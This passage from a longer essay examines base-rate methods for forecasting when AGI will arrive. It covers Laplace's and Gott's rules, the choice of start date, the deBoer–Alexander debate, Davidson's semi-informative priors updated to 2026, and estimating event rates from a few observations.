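Davidson objects mainly that Laplace's rule gives absurd figures for the first ten years of research. With yearly trials, it gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. He also objects that the forecast changes with trivial choices, such as counting months instead of years. Gott's rule avoids the second problem, but its early forecasts are just as optimistic. In 1966, when the field was ten years old, it would have given AGI an 86% chance of arriving by the end of 2026.

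The figures in the last column are similar because every row assumes an even chance of success on the first trial, so their similarity doesn't show that 70 years of evidence have corrected this early optimism. A forecaster who had given AGI a 1% chance in the first year, and updated at a comparable rate, would now give it about 6% for the next decade, half the figure from Laplace's rule. Davidson explains that someone using Laplace's rule doubts that AGI will arrive next year only because it hasn't arrived yet. That person should also doubt it because hard projects usually take a long time.

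Sevilla and Erdil accept this limitation. They recommend their formula as a rule of thumb and warn against using it when there are good reasons to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* partly defends the rule with the example of estimating how long a building will stand. The estimate should draw on what we know about other buildings, but someone who had never seen a building could reasonably start from Laplace's prior, even though the answer would be wrong.

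This defence works for Price's newcomer but not for a person asking about AGI. As Zabell argues, nobody can understand the description of an event without already knowing something about the event. John Maynard Keynes made the same point in 1921 by asking whether a person who knows no Arabic should give every statement in Arabic an even chance of being true. Davidson's isolated forecaster knows what a research project is, even though she has no news of AI's progress.

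### The year in which the search began

Laplace's and Gott's rules both require a starting date, and dates other than 1956 are also reasonable. The first five dates in the table come from Davidson. The last, 2012, is the year a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The forecasts apply Gott's rule as of the end of 2026.

| Start | Reason for starting there | Chance of AGI within ten years | Median date |
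|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 0.1% | About 9050 |
| 1650 | Philosophers begin trying to represent reasoning in symbols | 2.6% | 2402 |
| 1945 | The first digital computer | 11% | 2107 |
| 1956 | AI becomes a field of research | 12.5% | 2096 |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's becomes affordable | 28% | 2052 |
| 2012 | Deep learning begins to succeed | 42% | 2040 |

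Davidson judges a starting date by whether failures before it tell us much about the chance of success after it. By this test, a forecaster should ignore the 1970s if researchers then had no hope of building AGI because their computers were too weak. That view is reasonable but depends on a theory of what AGI requires, and Gott's and Laplace's rules were attractive because they needed no such theory.

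Starting in 2012 also relies on hindsight, because people consider that year a turning point on account of the progress that followed. A forecaster who moves the start date after every breakthrough will always be near the beginning of a new search, and so will always find that AGI is likely soon. If she moved it to the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, she would estimate a 71% chance of AGI within ten years. She could avoid this problem by choosing the date before seeing what followed, but in 2011 nobody had a reason to choose 2012.

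Very early start dates are misleading for a different reason. Starting in 5000 BC treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. Davidson corrects for this by weighting each year by the world's population, by economic growth or by technological progress, which he measures by the growth of French income per person. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as 139 to 220 modern years. When he applied Laplace's rule in 2020, it gave a 5% to 7% chance of AGI by 2036 with this correction and about 0.2% without it.

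### A random researcher instead of a random year

If ancient years should count for less because little research took place in them, recent years should perhaps count for more than the 1950s. If the field of AI doubles in size every five years, the total amount of research done since it began also doubles every five years, so the next five years will contain as much research as all the years before.

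An AI researcher could think of herself as randomly drawn from everyone who will work on AI until AGI arrives. By Gott's rule, there is then a 50% chance that at least as much research remains as has already been done. Cumulative research doubles every five years, so her median date for AGI is the end of 2031. The chance that AGI has still not arrived after t years is 2^(−t/5), which is 25% after ten years and 5% after about 22. Her 75% chance of AGI within ten years is six times the figure from counting calendar years.

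The field's age doesn't appear in this formula. Counting calendar years makes the hazard rate fall as the search gets older, but here the field's growth exactly offsets that fall, so the hazard rate stays at about 13% a year. The forecast therefore depends entirely on how fast the field grows, which is hard to measure. The sources that Davidson reviewed imply annual growth of between 3% and 21%. If the field grew at those rates instead of doubling every five years, the chance of AGI within ten years would be 26% at the lower rate and 85% at the higher.

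The 2015 forum post applied this reasoning to figures showing that the number of AI publications had doubled roughly every five to ten years. Its author concluded that AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2020 and would almost certainly exist before 2035. A similar forum argument a few years later put AGI at about 2030, though its author thought that accounting for past slumps in AI research would weaken the conclusion. If the field has doubled every five years since 2015, the first forecast implied about a 22% chance that AGI would not exist by the end of 2026. Counting calendar years from 1950, the 2015 author's starting date, implied about 86%. The absence of AGI since then therefore favours counting calendar years by roughly four to one, which is moderate evidence but not enough to persuade someone with strong reasons to prefer counting researchers.

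A researcher using this method in 1966 or 1986 would also have put AGI five years away. Both forecasts would have been wrong, but a defender of the method can reply that the field was small then. In a field that keeps doubling, half of all the work happens during the last doubling before AGI, so half of the researchers, weighted by the work they do, will find that AGI arrived before their median forecast. In Ord's terms, the method is well calibrated over the whole history of the field, but a researcher in 2026 cannot tell whether she is in the last doubling or one of the many before it.

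It is also unclear who should count as a random researcher. The 2015 post's author admitted that he did no AI research himself. A member of the public could just as well count herself as a random person living since 1956, which would give yet another date because the world's population has grown much more slowly than the field of AI. People who apply the Copernican principle assume that they are typical of a group, but they have to choose the group themselves.

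The time at which someone makes a forecast may not be random either. Gwern (2025) makes this point in *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument*, a parody about the forum LessWrong. Members of the forum had mentioned the doomsday argument, which uses our position in human history to estimate how long humanity will last, 44 times in 16 years. Gott's reasoning then gives an even chance that the mentions will stop within another 44 mentions, or by about 2041. Gwern adds that readers cannot reply by applying the same method to mentions of the parody, because the first reply would come at the beginning of that series and so could not be a random sample.

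Forecasts of AGI have a similar problem if people make them mainly when AI is in the news. If public interest increases as AGI gets closer, people tend to make forecasts later in the search than they would at random, so Gott's rule overestimates the remaining wait. But if every impressive demonstration produces a burst of interest, whether or not AGI is near, we don't know whether the rule overestimates or underestimates the wait.

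### The objection that the rule proves too much

A critic of these forum arguments replied that the method would give about the same answer for any event people had awaited equally long. Physicists have been trying to build a practical fusion power plant since the 1950s, for example, so the method gives fusion power roughly the same 12.5% chance within ten years as AGI. Supporters answer that the method is meant for cases where people are clearly trying to build something physically possible. They can also accept that someone who knows only when each effort began should give both the same forecast.

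Their answer doesn't deal with logically related events. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work, so it should be less likely than AGI to arrive by any given date. But researchers have gone 70 years without either, so Gott's rule gives both the same 12.5% chance.

The inconsistency can be much worse. In 70 years, AGI has never arrived on a Monday, so the rule gives a 12.5% chance that it will do so within the next ten years. It gives the same chance for each of the other six days. Together these add up to an 87.5% chance of AGI, seven times what the rule gives when applied directly to AGI.

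A defender could restrict the rule to events that are certain to happen eventually. That would exclude "AGI on a Monday", because AGI could first arrive on another day, but it would also exclude AGI itself, because nobody is certain that it will ever arrive. A better defence is that "AGI" is a sensible description of what researchers are trying to build and "AGI on a Monday" is not. This is true, but a forecaster needs to know something about AI research to see it, and once she uses that knowledge to choose the question, she has no good reason to ignore it when choosing the prior.

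### DeBoer and Alexander on living in special times

Gott's rule applied to AI assumes that 2026 is a typical year in the search for AGI. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, assumes instead that our lifetimes are typical of human history. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and he assumes they will last another 50,000. He puts a 100-year life at 0.33% of that total, though the correct figure is 0.033%. He thinks it very unlikely that such a small part of history includes the most important period, or even an especially important one, and uses this to argue against predictions that AI will soon transform civilisation. DeBoer accepts that special times exist, but he wants extraordinary evidence from anyone who claims to live in one, partly because people naturally exaggerate the importance of their own era.

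The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, replied that the right probability depends on how the event is distributed. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over calendar time, so deBoer's calculation is correct for them. Great playwrights are spread over everyone who has ever lived, about 7% of whom are alive today. Inventions are spread over technological and economic progress, most of which is recent.

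Alexander estimates how much of that progress has happened since deBoer was born. World output has risen from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion in that time, so about two thirds of absolute growth happened in deBoer's lifetime. But Alexander thinks proportional growth is a better measure. Raising a harvest from 10 bushels to 100 matters more than raising it from 10,000 to 10,100, even though the second adds more bushels. By this measure, about 20% of economic growth and 15% of productivity growth have happened since deBoer was born. Alexander therefore gives a 15% chance that the most important advance so far occurred in deBoer's lifetime, which is about 450 times deBoer's corrected figure.

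He then defines the singularity as an economic change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Two such changes have happened, so he doubles 15% and gets a prior of about 30% for another within a lifetime. This step is weaker than the previous one. If two revolutions are placed at random over all past progress, there is a 28% chance that at least one falls within a particular 15% of it. To apply that figure to the future, Alexander has to assume that revolutions will keep arriving at the same rate per unit of progress and that the next lifetime will bring as much progress as the last.

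Alexander's prior on its own also gives little support for expecting a transformation soon. A 30% chance spread evenly over an 80-year life is about 4% per decade, roughly a third of the chance of AGI in the next ten years under Gott's rule. The two figures are for different events, though, since AGI might arrive without causing an industrial revolution.

Alexander is less sure about an apocalypse. He notes that if the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all the people who had ever lived would have seen it, but he does not know how to turn this into the chance that it happens in our lifetimes. One way is to apply Gott's rule to lives instead of years. If the next lifetime adds as many people as are alive now, the chance that the species ends during it is 0.07 ÷ 1.07, or 6.5%. Applying the rule to the next 100 years, given the species' past 250,000, yields 0.04%. The two answers differ by a factor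 of more than 150, and the Copernican principle is equally compatible with both.

DeBoer, in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, answers that Alexander's reasoning would have given people in the 1810s, the 1860s or the 1910s just as much cause to think their times extraordinary. He also cites the economist Robert Gordon to argue that progress slowed sharply after 1970. American homes gained plumbing, electricity, refrigerators and telephones between 1910 and 1960, whereas the next fifty years mostly brought better versions of things that already existed.

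The slowdown is a good reason not to assume that progress will continue at its fastest historical rate. But Alexander had already allowed for some of it by using productivity figures to get his 15%. DeBoer's own history is also a problem for his principle. He dates the most consequential inventions to roughly 1830–1970, which is less than 0.06% of our species' past. A person in 1830 who followed his advice would have dismissed the possibility of those inventions. By deBoer's account, people in the 1860s and the 1910s who thought they lived in extraordinary times were right.

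DeBoer's argument is stronger against the claim that ours is the most important period of all. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) considers a careful version of that claim, in which a time is influential to the extent that spending resources directly at that time can be expected to do good. It concludes that ours is probably not the most influential time ever. Only one period can be the most influential, and if civilisation has a long future, there are a great many candidates. But AGI could arrive by 2036 without making this the most influential decade in history. DeBoer moves from "most important" to "particularly important" in consecutive sentences, but his arithmetic applies only to the first.

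Direct evidence can quickly outweigh whichever prior someone starts with. A reader of deBoer's essay compared his reasoning to that of a passenger who calculates the low average risk of a plane crash while ignoring that a wing has just come off. Alexander notes that the prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is 0.05%, but that someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should immediately abandon that figure.

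In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) defines AGI as AI that is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of existing by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Gott's rule with a 1956 start reaches the same probabilities in 2050, 2096 and 2236. Very little of this gap comes from Alexander's prior. He relies mainly on evidence about current AI, arguing that it is already intelligent enough for such work in some sense, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, and that remaining limitations hold it back.

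To test his view, deBoer has offered to bet Alexander that the American economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029, in a proposal Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*. Under the terms listed in *zeshen's shortform*, deBoer wins only if every condition holds. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and real output must not have grown by more than 35% since February 2026, which would take growth of over 10% a year. No official occupational category may lose half its jobs, though zeshen thinks this condition could fail without any general upheaval because some categories are small. DeBoer chose economic measures because people can reinterpret terms such as AGI after the fact. But businesses take time to adopt new technology, so he could win even if AGI had arrived in 2028.

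## Adding evidence from comparable technologies

Laplace's rule implies a 50% chance that AGI arrives in the first year of research. Davidson keeps the rule's method of updating but replaces this figure with a much lower one, based on how long comparable technologies took to develop. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. It does not account for how capable AI systems are or how fast they are improving.

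### The four inputs

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, describes the framework as a sequence of Bernoulli trials. These are attempts that all have the same chance of success, p, however the earlier attempts went. Nobody knows p, so the forecaster spreads her belief over its possible values. Davidson uses a beta distribution for this, which gives each value of p a weight proportional to

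p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

Here α and β are the numbers of virtual successes and failures, which are imaginary results the forecaster adds to the real ones. Setting both to 1 makes every value of p equally likely, which gives Laplace's rule.

The first-trial probability is the share of the imaginary trials that succeed, α ÷ (α + β). Each real failure then adds one to the number of trials. If the first-trial probability is 1/m, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

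α ÷ (α + β + n) = 1 ÷ (m + n/α)

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/300, there is one virtual success, and each calendar year from 1957 is a trial. AGI then had a 1/300 chance of arriving in 1957. After 64 failures, its chance of arriving in 2021 was 1/364. The chance of sixteen more failures, up to the end of 2036, was

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. This is Davidson's central estimate for calendar years, and Laplace's rule gave 20% for the same period.

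Few people have a view about the chance of AGI in 1957, so the first-trial probability is easier to judge when converted into a chance over many years. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/m means an even chance of success within the first m − 1 trials. A forecaster who chooses 1/300 gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within a century of 1956 and a 50% chance within 299 years.

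The number of virtual successes controls how quickly the forecaster changes her mind. If she starts at 1/100 a year and sees 100 years of failure, her estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/1,100 with a tenth of one, and 1/110 with ten. A very small number suits someone who thinks AGI is either easy or extremely hard, because a few failures rule out the easy case. A large number suits someone who already knows the difficulty well, perhaps from many similar projects. Davidson thinks neither describes our position in 1956, and he prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

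The remaining inputs are the start date and the definition of a trial. The start date matters much less here than it did for Gott's rule, where moving it from 1956 to 2000 more than doubled the ten-year forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same change raises Davidson's forecast only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because a forecaster who already expected a long search learns little from 44 years of failure.

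### Four reference classes

The first-trial probability affects the result most and has the weakest evidence behind it. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes, each sharing some feature with AGI.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a cautious estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
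| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Other high-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The argument from ambitious technologies starts with a list of eleven scientific and technical achievements, which took a median of 75 years. If AGI were typical of the list, its first-trial probability would be about 1/76. But the list contains only successes, and AGI may be harder than most of them, so Davidson's cautious estimate is a quarter of that.

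Some of the examples fit the class badly. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the work, Davidson notes that physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930 and had built an atomic bomb by 1945. Progress was very fast, but no field was trying to build an atomic bomb in 1930. A better test would take goals that fields had set in advance, including those they failed to reach, and count the successes. Davidson recommends this as future research.

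The argument from transformative technology sets an upper limit on the yearly chance of AGI, because AGI would be one kind of transformative development and cannot be more likely than all kinds combined. Davidson counts two such developments in human history, the Neolithic and industrial revolutions. Two in 10,000 years would make the yearly chance tiny, so he assumes that transformations are more likely in years with more technological progress. On that assumption, the chance of a transformative development in 1957 was between 1/40 and 1/130, depending on how he measures past progress. The limit is proportional to the number of revolutions, so counting four would double it. Someone who thinks AGI would be more transformative than either revolution has no past cases to count.

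Davidson checks that his method does not predict too many successes by applying it to other technologies under development. He supposes that scientific fields were working on ten potentially transformative technologies in 2020, and he expects fewer than 0.5 successes among them in ten years. If each had been under development as long as AI, a first-trial probability of 1/100 for each would imply about 0.6 successes in the decade, and 1/300 would imply about 0.3. The check is sensible, but the number ten is a guess, and Davidson puts very little trust in the exact limits.

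The figure for mathematical conjectures comes from the research group AI Impacts, which found that an unsolved notable conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. The comparison makes sense if AGI depends on one deep insight, such as a new algorithm. Its data are the best of the four because the group did not choose the conjectures for their difficulty and included unsolved ones. But it is also the least relevant comparison, since building AGI probably involves far more than proving a theorem.

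Davidson settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, without using a formula to combine these figures. He says another person's individual estimates could reasonably differ from his by a factor of three or more. The shorter account gives round limits for the two most informative classes, at least 1/1,000 for ambitious technology and at most 1/100 for transformative technology. Applied to calendar years, the range gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020.

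### Counting researchers and computing power

The calendar-year forecast assumes that AI research grows as fast as research in general. To drop that assumption, Davidson uses a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make them harder. As long as φ is below 1, each 1% increase in the total research so far raises A by a constant percentage. Davidson also assumes that every 1% rise in A is equally likely to produce AGI. A trial is then a fixed percentage increase in total research, and a field that grows at a steady rate completes the same number of trials every year.

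The American research workforce grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, so Davidson treats 4.3% growth as equivalent to one ordinary year. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose by about 11% a year over the two decades to 2019. At that rate, one year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 failed years up to 2020 become about 159 failed trials, and the next 16 years contain about 40 more trials. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

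*Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins with a complaint that some mathematical papers scatter their key assumptions through the text, which makes them hard to find. One example is the assumption that a typical field grows at 4.3%. Replacing that with 8.6%, the rate for the fastest-growing fields in Davidson's source, lowers the estimate from 8% to 5.1%.

A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's work, pointed out that the Copernican principle gives a much earlier date for AGI when applied to the amount of research done. This is because it gives every doubling of total research a 50% chance of producing AGI. In Davidson's central case, the first doubling has about a 6% chance, and the chance falls with each doubling that fails.

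He also considered counting each researcher-year as a trial, so that a field twice as large would complete twice as many trials a year. He rejected this because, if the number of researchers grew exponentially, the forecaster would be just as optimistic after a thousand years of failure as after fifty. It would also put most of the chance of AGI into a period of about twenty years, which he thinks nobody in 1956 could have identified.

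For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system. Davidson estimates in two ways how likely such a trial is to produce AGI. The first compares computing power with research. OpenAI found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research roughly doubled in that time, so Davidson treats one doubling of research as equivalent to five doublings of computing power. This gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036.

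Davidson's other method uses two estimates of biological computation: about 10^24 operations in a human brain's first 30 years, and about 10^41 in the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors. He considers assuming that AGI has an even chance of arriving by the time developers use one of these amounts on a single system. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. When he uses the evolutionary figure, he also assumes that AGI was impossible before developers could afford the computation needed to run a brain for two weeks, so he does not count earlier failures.

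Including the brain-based estimates raises the result for computing power from 10% to 15%, mostly because those earlier failures no longer count. Excluding them relies on a theory of what AGI requires, and Davidson admits that this departs from the spirit of the framework. The result also depends on the cost of training the largest system in 2036, for which he considers figures from $100 million to $100 billion.

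| What counts as a trial | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

### Combining the forecasts

A forecaster who is unsure which prior to use can divide her belief among several, but she then has to update the weights by Bayes' rule as years pass without AGI. Davidson calls the set of starting weights a hyperprior. Suppose she starts in 1956 with equal weight on two first-trial probabilities, 1/10 and 1/100. The chance of no AGI in the 64 years to 2020 is 12% under the first and 61% under the second. Her weights therefore become 17% and 83%, which lowers her forecast for AGI by 2036 from 13% with equal weights to 10%.

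Davidson found that leaving the weights fixed leads to contradictions, although he at first thought forecasters could do it. For example, a button might either have a 50% chance of making a sound at each press or never make one, with both possibilities equally likely. Someone with fixed weights gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, regardless of earlier presses. This implies a 58% chance of a sound within three presses, even though they also think there is a 50% chance that the button never makes one.

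In his combined forecast, Davidson gives a starting weight of 30% each to calendar years, research and computing power, and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Laplace's rule gives that last possibility no weight. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, 64 failures raise a starting weight of 20% on impossibility only to 23%, but if it is 1/10, the same failures raise the weight to 67%. Davidson regards such a large shift as implausible and takes it as a reason to reject high first-trial probabilities.

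After updating, Davidson gets an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low estimates are 1% and 5%, and his high estimates are 18% and 35%. He produces these by setting several inputs low together or high together, so they are not the ends of a statistical confidence interval. He sets the weights by intuition.

### If AGI requires several achievements

The basic model makes AGI more likely in 1957 than in any later year, which is clearly wrong. Nobody could have built AGI in a year, because researchers had to solve too many other problems first. Davidson examines this with a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, such as human-level vision and human-level planning. Each achievement has its own prior, and the chance of having AGI by a given year is the product of the chances of having each achievement by then.

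To compare this model with the basic one, Davidson keeps the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%. The yearly chance starts close to zero, rises for several decades and passes the basic model's after 25 to 50 years. The forecast for 2036 increases from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. Because the hundred-year chance is fixed, the model has to add to later years whatever probability it takes away from the 1950s, so the forecast rises even though a longer list of requirements should make AGI harder.

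In a related model, researchers must complete the steps in order, so the yearly chance stays low for longer. With ten steps, it overtakes the basic model's yearly chance after about fifty years. From then on, the two differ by less than a factor of two, because the forecaster knows only that at least one step remains, and that step could be the last.

The result is very different if she knows that several steps remain. Suppose three independent achievements are missing and each has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, the figure from Laplace's rule. The chance of all three is then 0.8%. But this figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If researchers had completed 997 of 1,000 steps, the model would still give 0.8%, because success on those 997 would not count as evidence that the last three are feasible.

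### The calculation at the end of 2026

Six more years have passed without AGI since Davidson made his forecasts. For calendar years with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is now

1 − 369/379 = 2.6%

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036, from the end of 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 12.3% |
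| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The fall from 4.2% to 2.6% is almost entirely due to the shorter period, with ten years left instead of sixteen. The chance for a single year has barely changed, from 1/364 to 1/370. Under the model, AGI had only a 1.6% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2026, so its absence provides little information. Still, each year without AGI moves the median date two years later, so it has gone from 2255 in 1956 to 2395 now.

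If the field has continued to grow by 11% a year, the forecast based on research has fallen from 8% to about 5%. Updating the forecast based on computing power would require the size of the largest training run in 2026 as well as the date. For the combined forecast, Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance by 2036 would drop from 8.0% to 4.6%. It must now be lower still, because another year has passed without AGI.

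These forecasts fell during years of rapid progress in AI because the calculation uses only one result of AI research, whether AGI exists. The calendar forecast would be the same if scores on the Remote Labor Index had not risen. Someone who learned of the progress would be wrong to lower her estimate just because these forecasts fell.

In 2021 Davidson warned that his near-term figures were too high, because the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI and his framework could not account for that. By 2026, leaving out the state of current systems may be making the figures too low. He presents the framework's estimates as a starting point to adjust using other evidence, and says they deserve less weight the more a person trusts evidence about actual AI systems.

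### Objections to the model

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's guide as posted on the forum LessWrong, said it makes no sense to speak of a first trial, doubted that its probability could have anything to do with later trials, and called the resulting prior "useless". Research does not divide naturally into attempts at AGI, and very little of the work done in 1957 could have been such an attempt.

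Davidson has a good answer to part of this. The framework assigns a probability to each possible amount of time or effort before AGI, and a forecaster can choose those probabilities directly, without mentioning trials. She might decide that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within a century and work backwards to the first-trial probability. If she counted months instead of years, that probability would be smaller, but the forecast would be practically the same. She therefore doesn't need to answer the question about 1957, but she still has to use the reference classes to justify the 25%.

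The choice of those classes is subjective, as Davidson repeatedly says. Reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, hard business problems, and the time from an invention's conception to its first working version. By that last measure, computers took about a century, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, and flight took from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson did not work out what these classes would imply. Several include goals that people pursued for centuries, so they could well support a first-trial probability below 1/1,000. He gives modern science more weight because AGI is the central aim of a well-funded field and most experts consider it feasible.

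Davidson also discusses the assumption of a constant chance per trial in his reply to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two of the academics who reviewed the report. The chance of AGI in a given year surely depends on what researchers have already discovered, and Davidson agrees that the assumption is false. He points out that the models with several achievements drop it and give similar results. He also argues that any reasonable alternative would change the forecast by less than a factor of two if the assumptions about AGI's difficulty and the growth of research stayed the same. He recognises one exception, a model in which AGI is unusually likely or unlikely to arrive in the years to 2036. Anyone who thinks that current systems are close to AGI, or that progress is about to stall, has such a model.

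Another reviewer thought the report neglected changes of this sort, such as a government turning against AI research or one country attacking another to stop it from reaching AGI first. The reviewer also thought forecasters would have to re-estimate the inputs after each breakthrough. The reviewer expected that ten clever people could easily think of more factors, and wanted the forecast to allow for those nobody had thought of. Davidson agreed that the report probably omits some important considerations and described it as one perspective among several.

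The same reviewer objected to merging many priors into a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, but we are much more confident in that figure for the fair coin. This difference in confidence can affect decisions. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to five views of AGI, and AGI is near according to only one of them. Preparing for AGI is worth 3 if it is near and nothing otherwise, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. Preparing is worth 0.6 on average, so a funder who wants the highest average value should not prepare. But a funder who wants to limit how much she could regret her choice should prepare, because she could lose at most 1 by preparing, compared with 2 by not preparing. The 8% forecast is enough for the first funder, but the second also needs the separate forecasts behind it.

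The framework handles "AGI on a Monday" better than Gott's rule does. A forecaster can give each day of the week a seventh of AGI's first-trial probability, or 1/2,100. The chances for the seven days over the next ten years then add up to 3.2%, close to the 2.6% for AGI. The forecaster can also give the discovery of the philosopher's stone a lower first-trial probability than AGI, because no serious field is looking for it and it is probably impossible.

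Smaller differences between targets are harder to account for. Davidson concedes that his judgements would probably not change if the definition of AGI were slightly easier or harder to meet. A forecaster using his reference classes could easily give the same first-trial probability to AGI and to high-level machine intelligence, even though the second also requires physical work.

### How much the failures count

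People who doubt that AGI is near often point out that researchers have been trying and failing for decades. Davidson thinks this is a good reason to reject very high forecasts but a poor reason to accept very low ones. His own low estimate of 1% comes almost entirely from a first-trial probability of 1/1,000. Someone who starts with that probability and sees 64 failures lowers her yearly estimate only to 1/1,064. She was already sceptical in 1956, before any of the failures, so she needs some other reason for her scepticism.

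Even someone who uses Laplace's rule and counts failures since 5000 BC, with less weight on ancient years, gets a 3% to 5% chance of AGI by 2036. The estimate was 5% to 7% in 2020 and has fallen mainly because less time is left.

The argument is right for forecasters whose beliefs resemble Davidson's, but it depends on the number of virtual successes. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036, given the failures up to 2020, is 8.9% for one virtual success but 2.0% for a tenth of one. Someone might choose the lower number if she thought in 1956 that a simple program would either produce general intelligence within a few decades or never come close. For her, the decades of failure would be strong evidence against early arrival. Davidson replies that nothing in the reference classes supports such a sharp division between easy and nearly impossible. He has not tested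 his preferred values on past forecasts, although he suggests doing so with a list of technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important.

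## What one, two or three events reveal about a rate

A forecaster who has seen an event happen at least once can estimate its rate by dividing the number of events by the years of observation. With only one, two or three events, that estimate could be far from the true rate, and the forecaster can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far.

### From a count to a range of rates

Suppose events follow a Poisson process with an unknown rate λ, and S of them occur in T years. A forecaster who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of λ can use a scale-free prior, which gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/λ. Like Jeffreys's prior on durations, it gives every tenfold range of rates the same total weight. Sevilla and Erdil show that it is the only prior that stays the same when the unit of time changes, for example from years to days.

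The likelihood of seeing S events in T years is proportional to λ^S × e^(−λT). Multiplying it by the prior gives the posterior:

weight on λ ∝ λ^(S − 1) × e^(−λT)

This is a gamma distribution with mean S ÷ T, the simple estimate. The distribution depends only on the number of events and the total time, not on the gaps between events. The table shows the results for a 20-year record.

| Events in 20 years | Mean rate | 95% interval for the rate | Upper end ÷ lower end |
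|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One every 20 years | One every 790 years to one every 5.4 years | 146 |
| 2 | One every 10 years | One every 83 years to one every 3.6 years | 23 |
| 3 | One every 6.7 years | One every 32 years to one every 2.8 years | 12 |
| 10 | One every 2 years | One every 4.2 years to one every 1.2 years | 3.6 |

The ratios in the last column are the same for a record of any length. The second event narrows the range more than any later one, and the upper end falls to twice the lower after about 32 events.

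To forecast the next t years, the forecaster averages the chance of no events over all the rates in the posterior:

P(no events in the next t years) = (1 + t/T)^(−S)

After three events in 20 years, the chance of none in the next 20 is 1/8, or 12.5%. Treating the mean rate as exactly right would give 5% instead. Long quiet periods are more likely than the mean rate implies, because the true rate may be much lower.

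The formula fails when S is zero because it then gives the event no chance of ever happening. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success to the count, which produces Gott's rule for a record with no events. For consistency, they recommend adding it to records with events too. This multiplies the weight on each rate by λ, which cancels the 1/λ in the prior and makes all rates equally likely at the start, as in Ord's derivation of Gott's rule.

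### Records that begin with an event

Forecasters often start a record at the first event they know of, because they can't tell whether anyone would have recorded an earlier one. Sevilla and Erdil give the example of pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population. Wikipedia lists three, the earliest in the second century. A record that starts with that pandemic will contain it whether such pandemics are common or rare, so its presence isn't evidence about the rate. The forecaster should therefore count two pandemics in roughly 1,850 years instead of three.

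This correction matters most when there are few events. Suppose a forecaster counts two milestones, Deep Blue's victory in 1997 and AlphaGo's in 2016. If she starts her record in 1956, both count and the mean rate is one every 35 years. If she starts in 1997, only AlphaGo's counts and the rate is about one every 30 years. Counting both from 1997 would give one every 15 years, twice the correct rate. With fourteen events, the same mistake would raise the estimate by only 8%.

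With the virtual success included, Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant rule has three cases:

| Record | Chance of no events in the next t years |
|---|---|
| No events in T years | (1 + t/T)^(−1) |
| S events in T years, from a start date chosen independently | (1 + t/T)^(−(S + 1)) |
| S events in T years, starting with the first event | (1 + t/T)^(−S) |

### Earthquakes in Chile

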